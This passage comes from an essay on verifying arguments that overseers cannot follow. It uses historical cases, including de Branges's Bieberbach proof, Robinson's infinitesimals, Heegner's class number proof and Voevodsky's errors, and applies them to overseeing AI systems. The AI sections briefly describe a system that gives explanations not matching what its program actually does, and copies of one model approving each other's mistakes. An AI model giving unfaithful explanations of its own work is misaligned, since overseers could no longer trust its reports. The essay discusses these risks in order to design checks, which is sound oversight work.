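Physicists also used the diagrams where Dyson's derivation did not apply. More than half of the articles Kaiser counted dealt with nuclear particles. For these, the number that corresponds to e² is between 7 and 57, rather than 1/137, so complicated diagrams contribute more than simple ones and physicists cannot stop calculating after a few terms. In 1951 Feynman warned Enrico Fermi, "Don't believe any calculation in meson theory which uses a Feynman diagram!" Physicists went on drawing them anyway, often as pictures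 of collisions or as a way to classify new particles. By the early 1960s Geoffrey Chew's group at Berkeley hoped to use the diagrams to build a new theory, which would replace the one from which Dyson had derived them. An overseer who knew that Dyson had justified the diagrams would still have had to check whether his derivation covered the way they were being used.

### The Leningrad seminar

In 1984 de Branges, a professor at Purdue University, announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions of the form f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …, where z is a complex number, pictured as a point in the plane. Such a function moves each point inside a circle of radius 1 to a new place. Large coefficients can make two points land together. For instance, z + z² sends both −0.4 and −0.6 to −0.24. Further terms can keep the points apart. Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured in 1916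 that if no two points land together, the size of aₙ is at most n. The function z + 2z² + 3z³ + … reaches this limit for every n. Before de Branges, mathematicians had proved the conjecture only up to n = 6.

Specialists had two reasons to doubt the proof. De Branges had announced incorrect results before, including one in 1964 on a famous problem about operators, and other people had published false proofs of Bieberbach's conjecture. Purdue News' *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem* (1984) reports that people generally expected a subtle error this time too. The argument was also long and relied on de Branges's own theory of operators on infinite-dimensional spaces whose points are power series, which experts on the conjecture did not normally use.

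In *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture*, de Branges (1985) describes how a seminar in Leningrad, which he visited on an academic exchange, checked his proof. The seminar specialised in this kind of function. For three weeks before he arrived, E. G. Emel'ianov prepared the seminar by presenting one of his earlier papers. Emel'ianov was the first to confirm the proof, and he found a variant that required no knowledge of the operator theory. Two other members, Isaak Milin and Arcadii Grinshpan, accepted Emel'ianov's argument as a proof of the conjecture. The seminar held five long evening sessions in April and May and confirmed the result in mid-May.

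*The de Branges Theorem on Univalent Functions* (FitzGerald and Pommerenke, 1985) gives the version of the argument that is easiest to follow. Let c₁, c₂, … be the coefficients of the power series for log(f(z)/z).

1. Milin had shown that Bieberbach's conjecture follows if, for every n, the sum of (n + 1 − k)(k|cₖ|² − 4/k) from k = 1 to n is never positive.
2. Charles Loewner had found a way in 1923 to deform f gradually as a time t runs from zero to infinity. The method works directly for only some functions, but these approximate all the others. Each cₖ now changes with t.
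3. Replace the factor n + 1 − k by a weight that starts at that value and shrinks to zero. The sum then starts as Milin's sum and ends at zero.
4. The sum's rate of change turns out to be a sum of squares, each multiplied by a positive multiple of the speed at which one of the weights shrinks. So if no weight ever grows, the sum never decreases.
5. Richard Askey and George Gasper had published an inequality in 1976 which guarantees that no weight grows.

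A sum that never decreases and ends at zero cannot have started above zero, so Milin's sum is never positive. Each step uses ideas that specialists in the field knew or could look up, and only de Branges's choice of weights was new.

Emel'ianov's version was a complete proof of the conjecture, so Milin and Grinshpan could judge it directly without establishing that it matched the original. If Emel'ianov had silently repaired an error by de Branges, the theorem would still have been true. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because the fault could have been in either the original or the translation. When critics simplify Shinichi Mochizuki's theory and find a fault, its defenders reply that the fault could be in the simplification.

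Shorter versions soon followed. FitzGerald and Pommerenke circulated theirs in July and August 1984, and de Branges credits it with helping to win general acceptance. In 1986 Zorn remarked in *The Bieberbach Conjecture* that some of the older proofs for single coefficients were longer and harder than the proof for all of them. In *A High-School Algebra, Wallet-Sized Proof, of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (1994), Zeilberger and his computer, credited as Ekhad, shortened an already brief proof by Lenard Weinstein. Grinshpan (1999) notes in *The Bieberbach Conjecture and Milin's Functionals* that the later simplifications kept the same key steps, and that nobody had yet proved the conjecture another way.

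The short versions leave out the theory that led de Branges to his weights. He planned to explain it in a book, and the Leningrad mathematicians advised him to publish the proof separately for people with no interest in the rest. But rewriting the proof also taught specialists something new. FitzGerald and Pommerenke showed that the method essentially forces the choice of weights, and that it fails as early as the third coefficient if applied directly to Bieberbach's conjecture instead of Milin's.

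### Why experts gave their time

Dyson, a go-between who had learned from both inventors, took about six months from the Pocono meeting to his first paper. In Leningrad, the translator was one of the people who had to be convinced. The seminar there reached its verdict about eleven weeks after de Branges finished the proof, but its members had to judge only one theorem, whereas physicists had to learn a way of calculating.

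The Leningrad group also had unusually good reasons to listen. De Branges was claiming to prove Milin's own conjecture, and Grinshpan had already proved its first three cases. Before de Branges had the last step, his colleague Walter Gautschi had also checked the necessary inequalities by computer, which was enough to confirm Bieberbach's conjecture up to the thirtieth coefficient. Many mathematicians had doubted the conjecture for odd coefficients from the nineteenth on, so if it were false, it might well have failed this test. Gautschi then called Askey to ask whether anyone knew more about the inequality, and learned that Askey and Gasper had proved it eight years earlier.

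Few experts closely studied de Branges's later claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, despite his success with Bieberbach's conjecture. He posted a claimed proof on his website in 2004, then revised and replaced it over the following years. Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li, a former student of de Branges's, had already shown that conditions central to an earlier approach of his do not hold for the functions he needed. Their result gave other specialists a reason to expect another failure, but it did not show that every later version was wrong. No group is known to have worked through any of those versions as the Leningrad seminar worked through his Bieberbach proof in 1984.

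### Testing a translation without its author

An AI system can restate its own argument in familiar terms within minutes, so overseers no longer have to wait for someone like Dyson or Emel'ianov to take an interest. But they must ask whether anyone other than the AI system can test the translation. Suppose the hospital's AI system rewrites its 300-page argument about the theatre program as a 40-page proof in terms the engineers know. If the 40 pages prove the claim about the actual program, the engineers can check them and ignore the original argument, just as Milin could ignore the operator theory.

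More often the overseer gets an explanation that proves nothing by itself. The system might tell her that the program "reserves cleaning time before it confirms a booking". She could ask an engineer to use this explanation to predict what the program will do with fifty difficult bookings the system has not seen, and then run the program to check the predictions. She could also have the engineer remove the cleaning rule from a copy of the program and ask the system to explain the copy. If the new explanation still mentions reserved cleaning time, the system is describing what such a program should do rather than what this one does.

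Translating the explanation back into the original representation is a weaker test. It can reveal a condition that the translator dropped, but not a mistake in the translator's dictionary. The surveyor's client would use his reversed rule to turn − 5 3 into 3 − 5. A colleague using the same rule would turn that back into − 5 3, and both would think the translation was correct. At least one test has to use something independent of the dictionary, such as the program's behaviour or Slotnick's separate calculation. This is hard to arrange for AI systems that translate a model's internal states into words, because nobody has a reliable dictionary for those states.

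## Justifying a new notation once for all its uses

Emel'ianov's version of de Branges's argument settled one theorem, and each further theorem proved with de Branges's operator theory would have needed its own translation. An overseer who expects many results in the same new language can instead ask for a proof that the language never leads to a false conclusion about things she could already discuss. Dyson's derivation did something like this for Feynman's diagrams. Mathematicians have an exact version of the idea, and its main test case is infinitely small numbers.

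### What the proof has to show

The square root of −1 is a simpler case. In 1572 Rafael Bombelli solved x³ = 15x + 4 with a formula that gave an expression containing √−121. No real number has a negative square, but he calculated with it anyway. In modern notation, with i for √−1, the formula gives x as the sum of the cube roots of 2 + 11i and 2 − 11i. These are 2 + i and 2 − i, so x = 4. Substituting 4 into the equation confirms the answer, since 64 = 60 + 4.

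That check covers one equation. In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton gave a justification that covers all of them. He treated a + bi as a pair of ordinary numbers (a, b), and multiplied pairs by the rule

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc).

The pair (0, 1) can replace i because its square is (−1, 0). Anyone can rewrite a proof that uses i, line by line, as a proof about pairs. So any fact about ordinary numbers proved using i also has a proof that doesn't use it.

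Logicians call an enlargement of this kind a *conservative extension*. Suppose an old theory consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of proof, and a new theory adds further symbols and axioms. The new theory is a conservative extension of the old one if

- it proves everything that the old theory proves, and
- every statement it proves that uses only the old language already had a proof in the old theory.

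A plausible rule can fail this test. For positive numbers, √a × √b = √(ab). If Bombelli had assumed the same for negative numbers, he could have argued that √−1 × √−1 = √1 = 1. The product is also −1 by definition, so he would have proved that 1 = −1, a statement that contains no new symbols and that the old theory does not prove.

A proof of conservativeness compares two theories but does not show that either is sound. A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. If the old theory is sound and the new one extends it conservatively, then everything the new theory proves in the old language is true. Any mistake in the old theory is also in the new one. Proving that the new theory is consistent, meaning free of contradiction, would not be enough, because a consistent theory can still be false.

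### Berkeley's objection

Gottfried Leibniz used infinitesimals in his calculus, quantities smaller than any positive number one could assign but not zero. To find how steeply the curve y = x² rises, he would let x grow by an infinitesimal dx.

1. The height becomes (x + dx)² = x² + 2x·dx + dx².
2. Subtracting the old height leaves a rise of 2x·dx + dx².
3. Dividing the rise by dx gives 2x + dx.
4. Dropping dx, because it is infinitely small, leaves 2x.

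At x = 3 the slope is therefore 6, which is correct.

The philosopher George Berkeley attacked the last step in *The Analyst* (1734). He wrote mainly about Newton's version, but his objection applies to both. Step 3 divides by dx, so dx cannot be zero, but step 4 treats it as zero. Berkeley argued that a mathematician who sets the increment to zero must give up every result he obtained by assuming it was not zero. If he sets it to zero from the start, he gets 0 divided by 0.

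Berkeley accepted the results but disputed the inference from correct results to a correct method, which Heaviside would also rely on 160 years later. He also tried to explain how a bad argument had reached the right answer, arguing that two errors cancelled. At x = 3, the curve y = x² has height 9, and its tangent meets the horizontal axis 9/6 = 1.5 units to the left. A line through the same point and a second point on the curve, whose x is larger by v, meets the axis 9/(6 + v) units to the left. If v is 0.1, that is about 1.475. Treating this line as the tangent makes the distance slightly too short, and then dropping v makes it longer by exactly the same amount.

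The objection is right about the argument in steps 1 to 4. His own explanation is less useful to an overseer, because it shows the cancellation only for particular curves, and she would have to show it again for each new curve.

### Limits, then infinitesimals again

Mathematicians kept using the calculus, and according to Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital*, its vagueness caused no problems for 150 years because people learned when they could rely on the methods. In the early nineteenth century, mathematicians encountered infinite sums and jagged curves that defied their intuition, and Augustin-Louis Cauchy, Karl Weierstrass and others re-examined the definitions.

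Weierstrass's definition of a limit removes the infinitesimal. If x grows by an ordinary nonzero number h, the average slope is 2x + h. This differs from 2x by less than any chosen tolerance, say 0.001, as long as h is smaller than that tolerance. The slope of the curve is *defined* as 2x, the number that the averages approach in this way. Berkeley's objection does not apply because h never becomes zero.

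Limits gave mathematicians a substitute for infinitesimals without settling whether infinitesimals had been safe to use. Many concluded that they had not. Bertrand Russell called them "unnecessary, erroneous, and self-contradictory", in a passage that *A philosophical history of infinitesimals* (Kanovei, Katz and colleagues, 2026) quotes with disapproval. Limits did show that infinitesimals were unnecessary, but the logician Abraham Robinson proved in the 1960s that they were not self-contradictory.

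Robinson enlarged the real numbers, the ordinary numbers on the number line, to a system of *hyperreal* numbers. Keisler's *Foundations of Infinitesimal Calculus* (2007) gives axioms for this system. The hyperreals obey the usual laws of arithmetic and order, and they include a positive number ε that is smaller than every positive real number, so its reciprocal 1/ε is larger than every real number. Each hyperreal that is not infinite is infinitely close to exactly one real number, its *standard part*. There is only one because two such real numbers would differ by a real number smaller in size than every positive real, and only zero is that small.

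Steps 1 to 3 of the example stay as they were, with dx any infinitesimal other than zero. Step 4 becomes

slope = standard part of (2x + dx) = 2x.

The definition of slope now includes taking the standard part, much as an invoice may include rounding to the nearest penny. This gives 2x from 2x + dx without claiming that dx is zero or that the two expressions are equal.

To show that the axioms are safe, a mathematician can build hyperreals out of sequences of real numbers, as Hamilton built i out of pairs. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, … serves as an infinitesimal, and it counts as smaller than 0.01 because all its terms after the hundredth are. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … is harder to compare with 0 because its terms keep changing sign, so the construction needs an ultrafilter, which decides consistently which sets of positions count. Because the construction takes place inside ordinary set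 theory, a theorem about real numbers proved with hyperreals is already a theorem of ordinary set theory.

The usual way to get an ultrafilter relies on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them, and some mathematicians prefer to avoid it. Hrbacek and Katz (2020), in *Infinitesimal analysis without the Axiom of Choice*, met this objection with a theory called SPOT, which adds the word "standard" and three axioms to ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice. They proved that SPOT is a conservative extension of ZF. *Effective infinitesimals in R* (2023) concludes from this that SPOT requires no commitments beyond those of ZF. This does not reassure someone who doubts ZF itself. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, ZF cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so every such guarantee rests on some theory that the overseer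 already trusts.

### Which old facts carry over

Robinson's *transfer principle* specifies which facts about real numbers also hold for hyperreals. In Keisler's version, if every real solution of one set of equations and inequalities also solves another set, the same is true of every hyperreal solution. For instance, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for all real numbers, so it also holds when b is infinitesimal. Step 1 of the example uses this identity with an infinitesimal b.

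The principle does not let a user conclude that every hyperreal is smaller than one of the counting numbers 1, 2, 3, and so on, even though every real number is. The hyperreal 1/ε is larger than all the counting numbers. When a user transfers a statement, she must replace each set in it with its enlarged version, and the enlarged set of counting numbers includes infinite numbers, such as the one built from the sequence 1, 2, 3, …. The transferred statement, that every hyperreal is smaller than some member of this enlarged set, is true but does not rule out infinite numbers.

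It is easy to carry over too many assumptions, and Kanovei and colleagues find an example in a book by Thomas Sonar on the history of analysis. A horn angle is the angle between a curve and its tangent. It is smaller than any angle between straight lines, however many times that angle is halved, so Sonar concludes that it must be zero. This follows only if infinitesimal angles don't exist, which was the question.

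### Whether Robinson vindicated Leibniz

Keisler writes that Robinson carried out what Leibniz had suggested. Kanovei and colleagues match the modern axioms to Leibniz's own principles. Leibniz wrote that the rules of the finite succeed in the infinite, which resembles the transfer principle. He also said he used equality up to discardable terms rather than exact equality, which resembles taking the standard part. If Kanovei and colleagues are right, Leibniz never set dx to zero, and Berkeley's objection does not apply to him.

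Other historians reject this reading. Arthur and Rabouin, in *On the Unviability of Interpreting Leibniz's Infinitesimals through Non-standard analysis*, argue that it rests on misunderstandings, and return to what Leibniz meant by quantity, number and magnitude. On their account, he thought infinitesimals were contradictory. *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013) describes and opposes a related view, that he used them as shorthand that a longer argument could always replace. Katz and Kuhlemann (2025), in *Leibniz's contested infinitesimals*, accuse Arthur and Rabouin of deliberate omissions. Even Robinson's defenders limit their claim. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) argues that Robinson's framework fits Leibniz's procedures better than Weierstrass's does, but not that Leibniz anticipated the modern theory.

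The resemblances are real, but they cannot show what Leibniz had in mind, and the safety of modern infinitesimals does not depend on what he meant. The dispute matters to an overseer because a conservativeness proof covers only arguments that follow the stated rules. Before relying on the proof for an argument from 1690, someone has to check that the argument's steps fit those rules. The same is true for arguments in any notation that people used before anyone wrote down its rules.

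The general justification for Heaviside's operators also came later. The Laplace transform turns a function y of time into a function Y of a new variable s. It turns the rate of change y′ into sY − y(0), so s plays the role of Heaviside's p, and the subtracted term supplies the starting value that his algebra left out. For y′ + 2y = 1 with a starting current of 3, the equation becomes sY − 3 + 2Y = 1/s. Solving for Y and reversing the transform gives 1/2 + (5/2)e^(−2t), the correct answer, which the five steps did not give. Some functions grow too fast to have a transform. In the 1950s Jan Mikusiński avoided this restriction by building fractions out of functions, as one builds fractions out of whole numbers, and p is one of these fractions.

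### Frege's notation and Russell's paradox

Frege's logic of 1879 came in a notation that spread across the page in two dimensions. He wrote "if A, then B" like this:

```
|----+---- B
     |
     +---- A
```

The stroke at the far left asserts the whole statement, and the branch below holds the condition. In a complicated statement, the branches show which conclusion depends on which conditions. They also take up a lot of paper, as the logician Ernst Schröder complained in a review, and hardly anyone adopted them. But Frege's treatment of "every" and "some", which could distinguish "every number has a larger one" from "some number is larger than every other", became standard in the one-line notation of Giuseppe Peano and Russell. Charles Peirce's circle in America arrived at a similar treatment independently.

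In 1893 Frege published the first volume of a larger system from which he meant to derive arithmetic. Under one of its axioms, Basic Law V, two concepts have the same class exactly when the same things fall under both. In Frege's system this gives every concept a class, which can itself be a member of classes, so the axiom is riskier than it sounds.

Russell wrote to Frege in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* was in press, to describe a contradiction in its system. Some classes are not members of themselves. The class of all cats, for instance, is not a cat. Let R be the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. If R is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is.

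A single contradiction lets the system prove every statement of arithmetic, true or false, so the system is not a conservative extension. Let P be the statement that R is a member of itself. The system proves P, and therefore "P or 1 = 2". It also proves that P is false, which leaves 1 = 2. The same steps work for any other statement in place of 1 = 2. Frege added an appendix with a weakened law, but later logicians derived a contradiction from that too, assuming that at least two things exist.

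Basic Law V leads to the same contradiction in Peano's symbols, so Frege's notation was not at fault. He stated his rules more explicitly than any mathematician before him and left no gaps in his proofs, so a reader could have checked every line without finding an invalid step. He even wrote in the preface that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over that law. But unlike Hamilton with i, he had no translation of his classes into something readers already trusted.

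Much of Frege's work survived. In the 1980s philosophers noticed that he had used the law mainly to derive one principle, that two collections have the same number when their members can be paired off one to one. Arithmetic follows from this principle, and George Boolos showed in 1987 that the principle is consistent if a standard theory of numbers and sets of numbers is consistent.

### When an AI system invents the notation

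Suppose an AI system plans railway timetables and uses its own notation to argue that they are safe. An engineer needs three days to translate one argument. Proving the notation sound takes sixty days, after which a program can check within minutes whether an argument follows the notation's rules. With more than twenty arguments, this takes less time than translating them all. The program must also be correct, which people have proved for some proof checkers. The AI system may write the soundness proof itself if it uses a language the engineers can check. They can then concentrate on examining that one proof carefully.

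These savings depend on the notation staying the same. If the system adds a rule, somebody must extend the proof to cover it. Checking each translation separately is better for a system that changes its rules for every problem.

The engineers must also avoid reading old meanings into the new symbols. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, describes how the mathematician Edward Huntington, writing axioms for the algebra of logic in the early 1900s, drew circles around familiar signs such as +. The circles made the signs look strange enough to remind readers that they had only the properties he had stated. If an AI system calls a stretch of track "clear" in a technical sense, engineers may mistakenly assume the word has its ordinary meaning.

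Venkatesh thinks machine reasoning may change mathematical language so much that today's mathematicians and those of the near future would barely understand one another. A proof of conservativeness would let today's mathematicians accept later answers to their own questions, but they might not learn much from them, because it guarantees only that a proof in the old language exists, not that it is short enough to read. Conservativeness also covers only conclusions stated in the old language. If the railway's system reports that two trains never meet, the engineers can rely on it. If a result is about a newly defined quantity, such as the power-cut program's *q*, overseers still have to find out what the quantity measures.

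Any soundness proof lists the steps a notation allows and shows that each one leads from truths only to truths. Latent reasoning has no such list. Definite arithmetic determines the numbers in a model's next internal state, but not which conclusions follow from which premises, and further training changes that arithmetic. Without a stated meaning for the numbers, nobody can even formulate the claim that a step preserves truth. An overseer can instead require the model to write out a finished argument in a notation with fixed rules, and judge that argument without regard to the states that produced it.

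## How experts have misjudged work they could not follow

Checking a result by tests, translations or soundness proofs takes work, and mathematicians who use a published theorem have usually done none of it. They rely on the author's reputation and earlier results, on whether the theorem matches their expectations, and on a few colleagues who say they have read the proof. The undated essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* argues that a speaker's credentials should count for little once a judge has heard and understood the full technical argument. A judge who cannot understand it still has to give weight to credentials. Experts in that position have accepted false results and dismissed correct ones.

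### The Italian geometers

From about 1885 to 1935, a group of geometers centred on Rome worked out much of the theory of algebraic surfaces, which are defined by polynomial equations. Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi led the group. Their main achievement was to classify these surfaces into a few broad families.

Castelnuovo compared his and Enriques's method to experimental science, as De Toffoli and Fontanari recount in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022). The two men imagined many example surfaces and sorted them into two groups, one that behaved much like curves and one full of exceptions. They guessed at properties that both groups might share, and tested these guesses on new examples before looking for a proof.

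Enriques did not always feel the need for a proof. He and his student Fabio Conforto had both tried and failed to prove a statement, and on a walk Conforto told him that he could not see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and replied that Conforto might as well say he didn't see the dog. They included the statement in their book on rational surfaces anyway. De Toffoli and Fontanari accept that this kind of insight often led the Italians to the truth. But colleagues who lacked it could not check the arguments step by step, so mistakes went unnoticed.

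One of the mistakes is now easy to demonstrate. In 1946 Severi published an argument that a surface of degree six has at most 52 nodes, points where the surface pinches together like two cones meeting at their tips. Wolf Barth's surface of 1996 has 65. With φ = (1 + √5)/2, its equation is

4(φ²x² − y²)(φ²y² − z²)(φ²z² − x²) = (1 + 2φ)(x² + y² + z² − 1)².

At the point (1, 1, 1), both sides of the equation equal 4φ³, and both change at the same rate, 8φ³, as x, y or z increases. At an ordinary point of the surface, the rates would differ in at least one direction. The equation has the symmetries of an icosahedron, which carry this node to 19 others. Another 30 nodes lie on a sphere and 15 lie at infinity, for a total of 65. So Severi's conclusion is false, and a reader can know this without finding the flaw in his argument.

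Other errors were harder to notice because the conclusion was true. In 1904 Enriques published a proof that, roughly, if a suitable curve on a surface can move an infinitely small distance in some direction, then it can really move that way. Severi pointed out a gap in 1921, and the two men were still arguing about it when Enriques died in 1946. Henri Poincaré had proved the theorem's main consequence by other methods in 1910, so geometers who relied on it ran into no contradictions.

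Personal authority also discouraged criticism. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo (2018), in *Francesco Severi*, print a letter in which Severi tells a younger colleague, Beniamino Segre, that Segre does not understand algebraic geometry deeply enough to judge it reliably. The letter was about a draft history of the subject, not a proof, but anyone who doubted one of Severi's theorems had reason to expect a similar reply.

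Oscar Zariski, who had studied in Rome, became convinced that the subject needed new foundations when he tried to set out the Italian proofs in a 1935 book. He and André Weil rebuilt it on abstract algebra. Weil's 1946 book defined exactly how many times two curves meet at a point where they touch. The Italians had often settled such questions by imagining the curves moved slightly apart and counting the crossings. With exact definitions, a critic could point to the step that failed instead of saying that he did not see it.

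Around 1960 Alexander Grothendieck introduced schemes, a more general kind of space that allows non-zero quantities whose square is zero. These quantities make the idea of an infinitely small first step precise. In a 1966 book, David Mumford used schemes to prove Enriques's theorem algebraically. The theorem fails in some number systems where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0, so any correct proof must use something that is false in those systems. Nothing in Enriques's picture of moving curves indicated this.

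Most of the school's central results survived. Kunihiko Kodaira proved the classification again in the 1960s and extended it. A counting principle that Castelnuovo used in 1889 also turned out to be sound. He had told his readers that it rested more on intuition than on real mathematical reasoning, so they knew his results depended on an unproved principle. Felix Klein, and later Severi, proved it.

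### Heegner's proof

Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. This can fail when mathematicians enlarge the number system with the square root of a negative number. With √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. If factorisation stays unique, the system has *class number one*. Each system is identified by a negative number called its discriminant. The class number one theorem states that exactly nine of these systems have class number one, those with discriminants −3, −4, −7, −8, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163.

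Carl Friedrich Gauss published tables of class numbers in 1801 and conjectured that they were complete. Goldfeld (1985), in *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields*, describes how Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved in 1934 that at most one discriminant could exist beyond the known nine. Harold Stark later calculated that a tenth discriminant would have more than ten million digits, but this did not rule it out.

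Kurt Heegner, a German mathematician without a university post, published a proof that there is no tenth in *Diophantine analysis and modular forms* (1952). Leaving aside a few easy cases, it goes like this:

1. Each system with class number one gives a whole-number solution of y² = 2x(x³ + 1).
2. That equation has exactly six whole-number solutions.
3. Each solution leads back to a discriminant that is already on the list.

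Step 3 is to calculate −4z(z³ + 4), where z = 2(x² + y). The solution x = 2, y = 6 gives z = 20 and a result of −640,320, which an older theory associates with the discriminant −163.

| Solution (x, y) | −4z(z³ + 4) | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| (1, −2) | −32 | −11 |
| (−1, 0) | −96 | −19 |
| (2, −6) | −960 | −43 |
| (1, 2) | −5,280 | −67 |
| (2, 6) | −640,320 | −163 |

Anyone with a calculator can check the table, but step 1 is much harder to check. Heegner drew on the theory of modular functions in Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*, a textbook more than forty years old, and simply stated that the values he needed were whole numbers. According to *Heegner Points* (Birch, 2004), by 1952 nobody was left who knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done.

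In a 2011 re-review of Heegner's *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, Samuel Patterson concludes that neither original reviewer had made much effort to follow the argument. One wrote that he found the proofs incomprehensible in several places, and the other reported the result without comment. Specialists came to believe that the proof had a gap because it relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. In *The Gauss Class-Number Problems*, Stark (2007) recalls that people at a 1963 conference in Boulder reaffirmed that Heegner was wrong. Birch had been told the same before he first saw the paper in 1966.

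Heegner did use Weber's conjecture, but only in other parts of the paper. Stark calls the claim that the class number proof relied on it "absolutely false". Heegner died in early 1965. In 1966 and 1967 Alan Baker and Stark published their own proofs, which established the theorem but did not show that Heegner's argument was valid. Stark's proof led others to read Heegner properly. Birch, whose German was poor, had to read Weber first, and had decided by the end of 1967 that Heegner was right. Max Deuring and Stark each published a way round the supposed gap.

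Some of the doubt was reasonable. Heegner wrote tersely and used outdated terms. Patterson adds that Heegner was the first to solve an open problem using the full theory of complex multiplication, the part of Weber's subject that step 1 depends on, and that its literature contained errors. In earlier applications, mathematicians could confirm the conclusion by other means. A specialist in 1955 could fairly have said that nobody had verified the proof, but to say it was wrong he needed to know of a false step or a tenth discriminant, and nobody had found either.

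Patterson suspects that leading German mathematicians would have tried harder if Heegner had been an established figure. They may not have known much about him. Birch and Goldfeld describe him as a schoolteacher, whereas Patterson, in *The life of Kurt Heegner*, calls him a private scholar who worked on electronic engineering and mathematics. Patterson writes that imaginative stories about Heegner had circulated because so few facts were available.

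The neglect also delayed other work. The same paper contains a way to construct points on elliptic curves, which are curves given by certain cubic equations. According to Birch, this part was clearly correct, but nobody realised that it contained a valuable new method. Birch developed it into what mathematicians now call Heegner points. In the 1980s Benedict Gross and Don Zagier used these points to complete a method for finding every discriminant with any given class number. The original theorem now has many proofs, including Baran's in *A Modular Curve of Level 9 and the Class Number One Problem* (2008) and the thirteen in *CM fibers of Shimura parametrizations and thirteen proofs of the class number* (2026).

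### Voevodsky's two errors

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal in 2002, and other mathematicians trusted his papers. In *Univalent Foundations*, a 2014 lecture in Princeton, he described what happened to two of those papers.

Voevodsky wrote the first paper in 1992–93. It supplied a foundation for motivic cohomology, a theory that helps mathematicians study the solutions of polynomial equations. From 1993 several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work. In 1999–2000 Pierre Deligne attended Voevodsky's lectures, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false as stated. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, and a corrected version of the paper appeared in 2006. Earlier use of the paper had not exposed the error because the results that people drew from it were true.

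The other paper, which Voevodsky wrote with Michael Kapranov, appeared around 1990 and claimed to prove an idea of Grothendieck's about higher-dimensional structures. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that its main result could not be true. He could not say where the mistake was, so readers did not know whether the paper or his counterexample was wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar criticism and persuaded each other that it did not apply, and Voevodsky believed this until the autumn of 2013. Other researchers stopped using the result, but nobody came forward to challenge Voevodsky and Kapranov.

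Voevodsky did not think the first error was an accident. He thought that a technical argument by a trusted author that resembles arguments known to be correct "is hardly ever checked in detail". He also cited a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, which contained a faulty paragraph that eventually took 30 pages to replace.

By the time he found the false lemma, Voevodsky was working on even more complicated structures, whose formulas were three-dimensional diagrams. He realised that a sufficiently careful account would be very hard to read, and he doubted that anyone would catch his mistakes. In a 2012 interview that Rodin quotes in *Univalent Foundations and Applied Mathematics* (2022), Voevodsky predicted that papers would sooner or later become too difficult to check in detail and that errors would accumulate.

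Voevodsky decided that the only lasting solution was to have computers verify proofs. Around 2000 he looked for a practical proof assistant but could not find one. Simpson and Thomas Hales were among the few mathematicians working on the problem. Hales's referees had been unable to fully certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Voevodsky came to think that the usual foundations of mathematics were part of the difficulty, because they could not directly express statements about the structures he studied. He developed *univalent foundations*, which take abstract shapes instead of sets as the basic objects and use a formal language that a computer can check. By 2014 he did his own mathematics in a proof assistant and no longer worried about how to convince others that he was right.

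### How often experts get it wrong

Severi, Heegner and Voevodsky are good examples because somebody eventually found out who was right, but for the same reason nobody can estimate an error rate from them. Trust in a false theorem looks well placed until somebody notices the error, and the rejection of a correct proof looks sound if specialists never reread it. Heegner's proof might still look rightly rejected if Stark had not come across it in 1963 and later proved the theorem himself.

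The cases also leave out the many occasions when reputation was a good guide. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 claimed solutions of famous problems from unknown authors, and three are correct. An editor who rejects them all unread is right 99.7% of the time, but historians will write about the three she got wrong. Judging her policy requires knowing how valuable those three were and how long it would have taken to read the rest.

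Siobhan Roberts wrote in Nautilus in 2015 that Voevodsky had made two errors in about 60 papers. This counts only the errors that somebody found, and Roberts was writing about him because of them. To estimate a general rate, researchers would have to completely check a random sample of published proofs. Even a low rate could matter, because results build on one another. If one paper in thirty contained a serious error, and the errors were independent, a theorem that relied on twenty papers would have about a 49% chance of relying on at least one with a serious error. Mathematicians could repair many of these errors, as Voevodsky repaired his lemma, but only after someone had found them.

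### Reputation and AI systems

A mathematician's reputation is informative partly because she changes slowly, so her last ten papers are evidence about the next one. Someone who has proved hard theorems about surfaces is also unlikely to make bad mistakes in elementary algebra, and she has a reason to be careful, since a false claim would damage her reputation. An overseer cannot assume any of this about an AI system.

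Suppose engineers have checked 300 timetables that the railway's AI system produced for single-track lines and found no errors. The system's error rate on such timetables is then probably no higher than about 1%. But this record is much weaker evidence about its timetables for junctions, even if the engineers find junctions easier. People judge a task's difficulty by human abilities, and a system can be excellent at one task and unreliable at another that looks simpler. Similarly, a spectacular success, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, is weak evidence that the same system's next routine lemma will be correct.

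The record also applies to only one version of the system. If the developer replaces the model every two months and the engineers can check only 100 timetables in that time, they will never reach 300 for any version. A hundred timetables without an error would only put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%. Each new version may well be better on average but worse on some kinds of line.

Reports from other readers are also less useful when an AI model produces the work. If a mathematician misunderstands a lemma, the mistake affects her own papers, and a colleague who learned the subject elsewhere may notice it. A widely used model could repeat the same mistake in thousands of arguments in a day, and a second copy of the model would probably approve them. The overseer also can't learn much from how well an argument reads, since Heegner's paper was awkward but correct, and an AI system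 can write up a false proof as smoothly as a true one.

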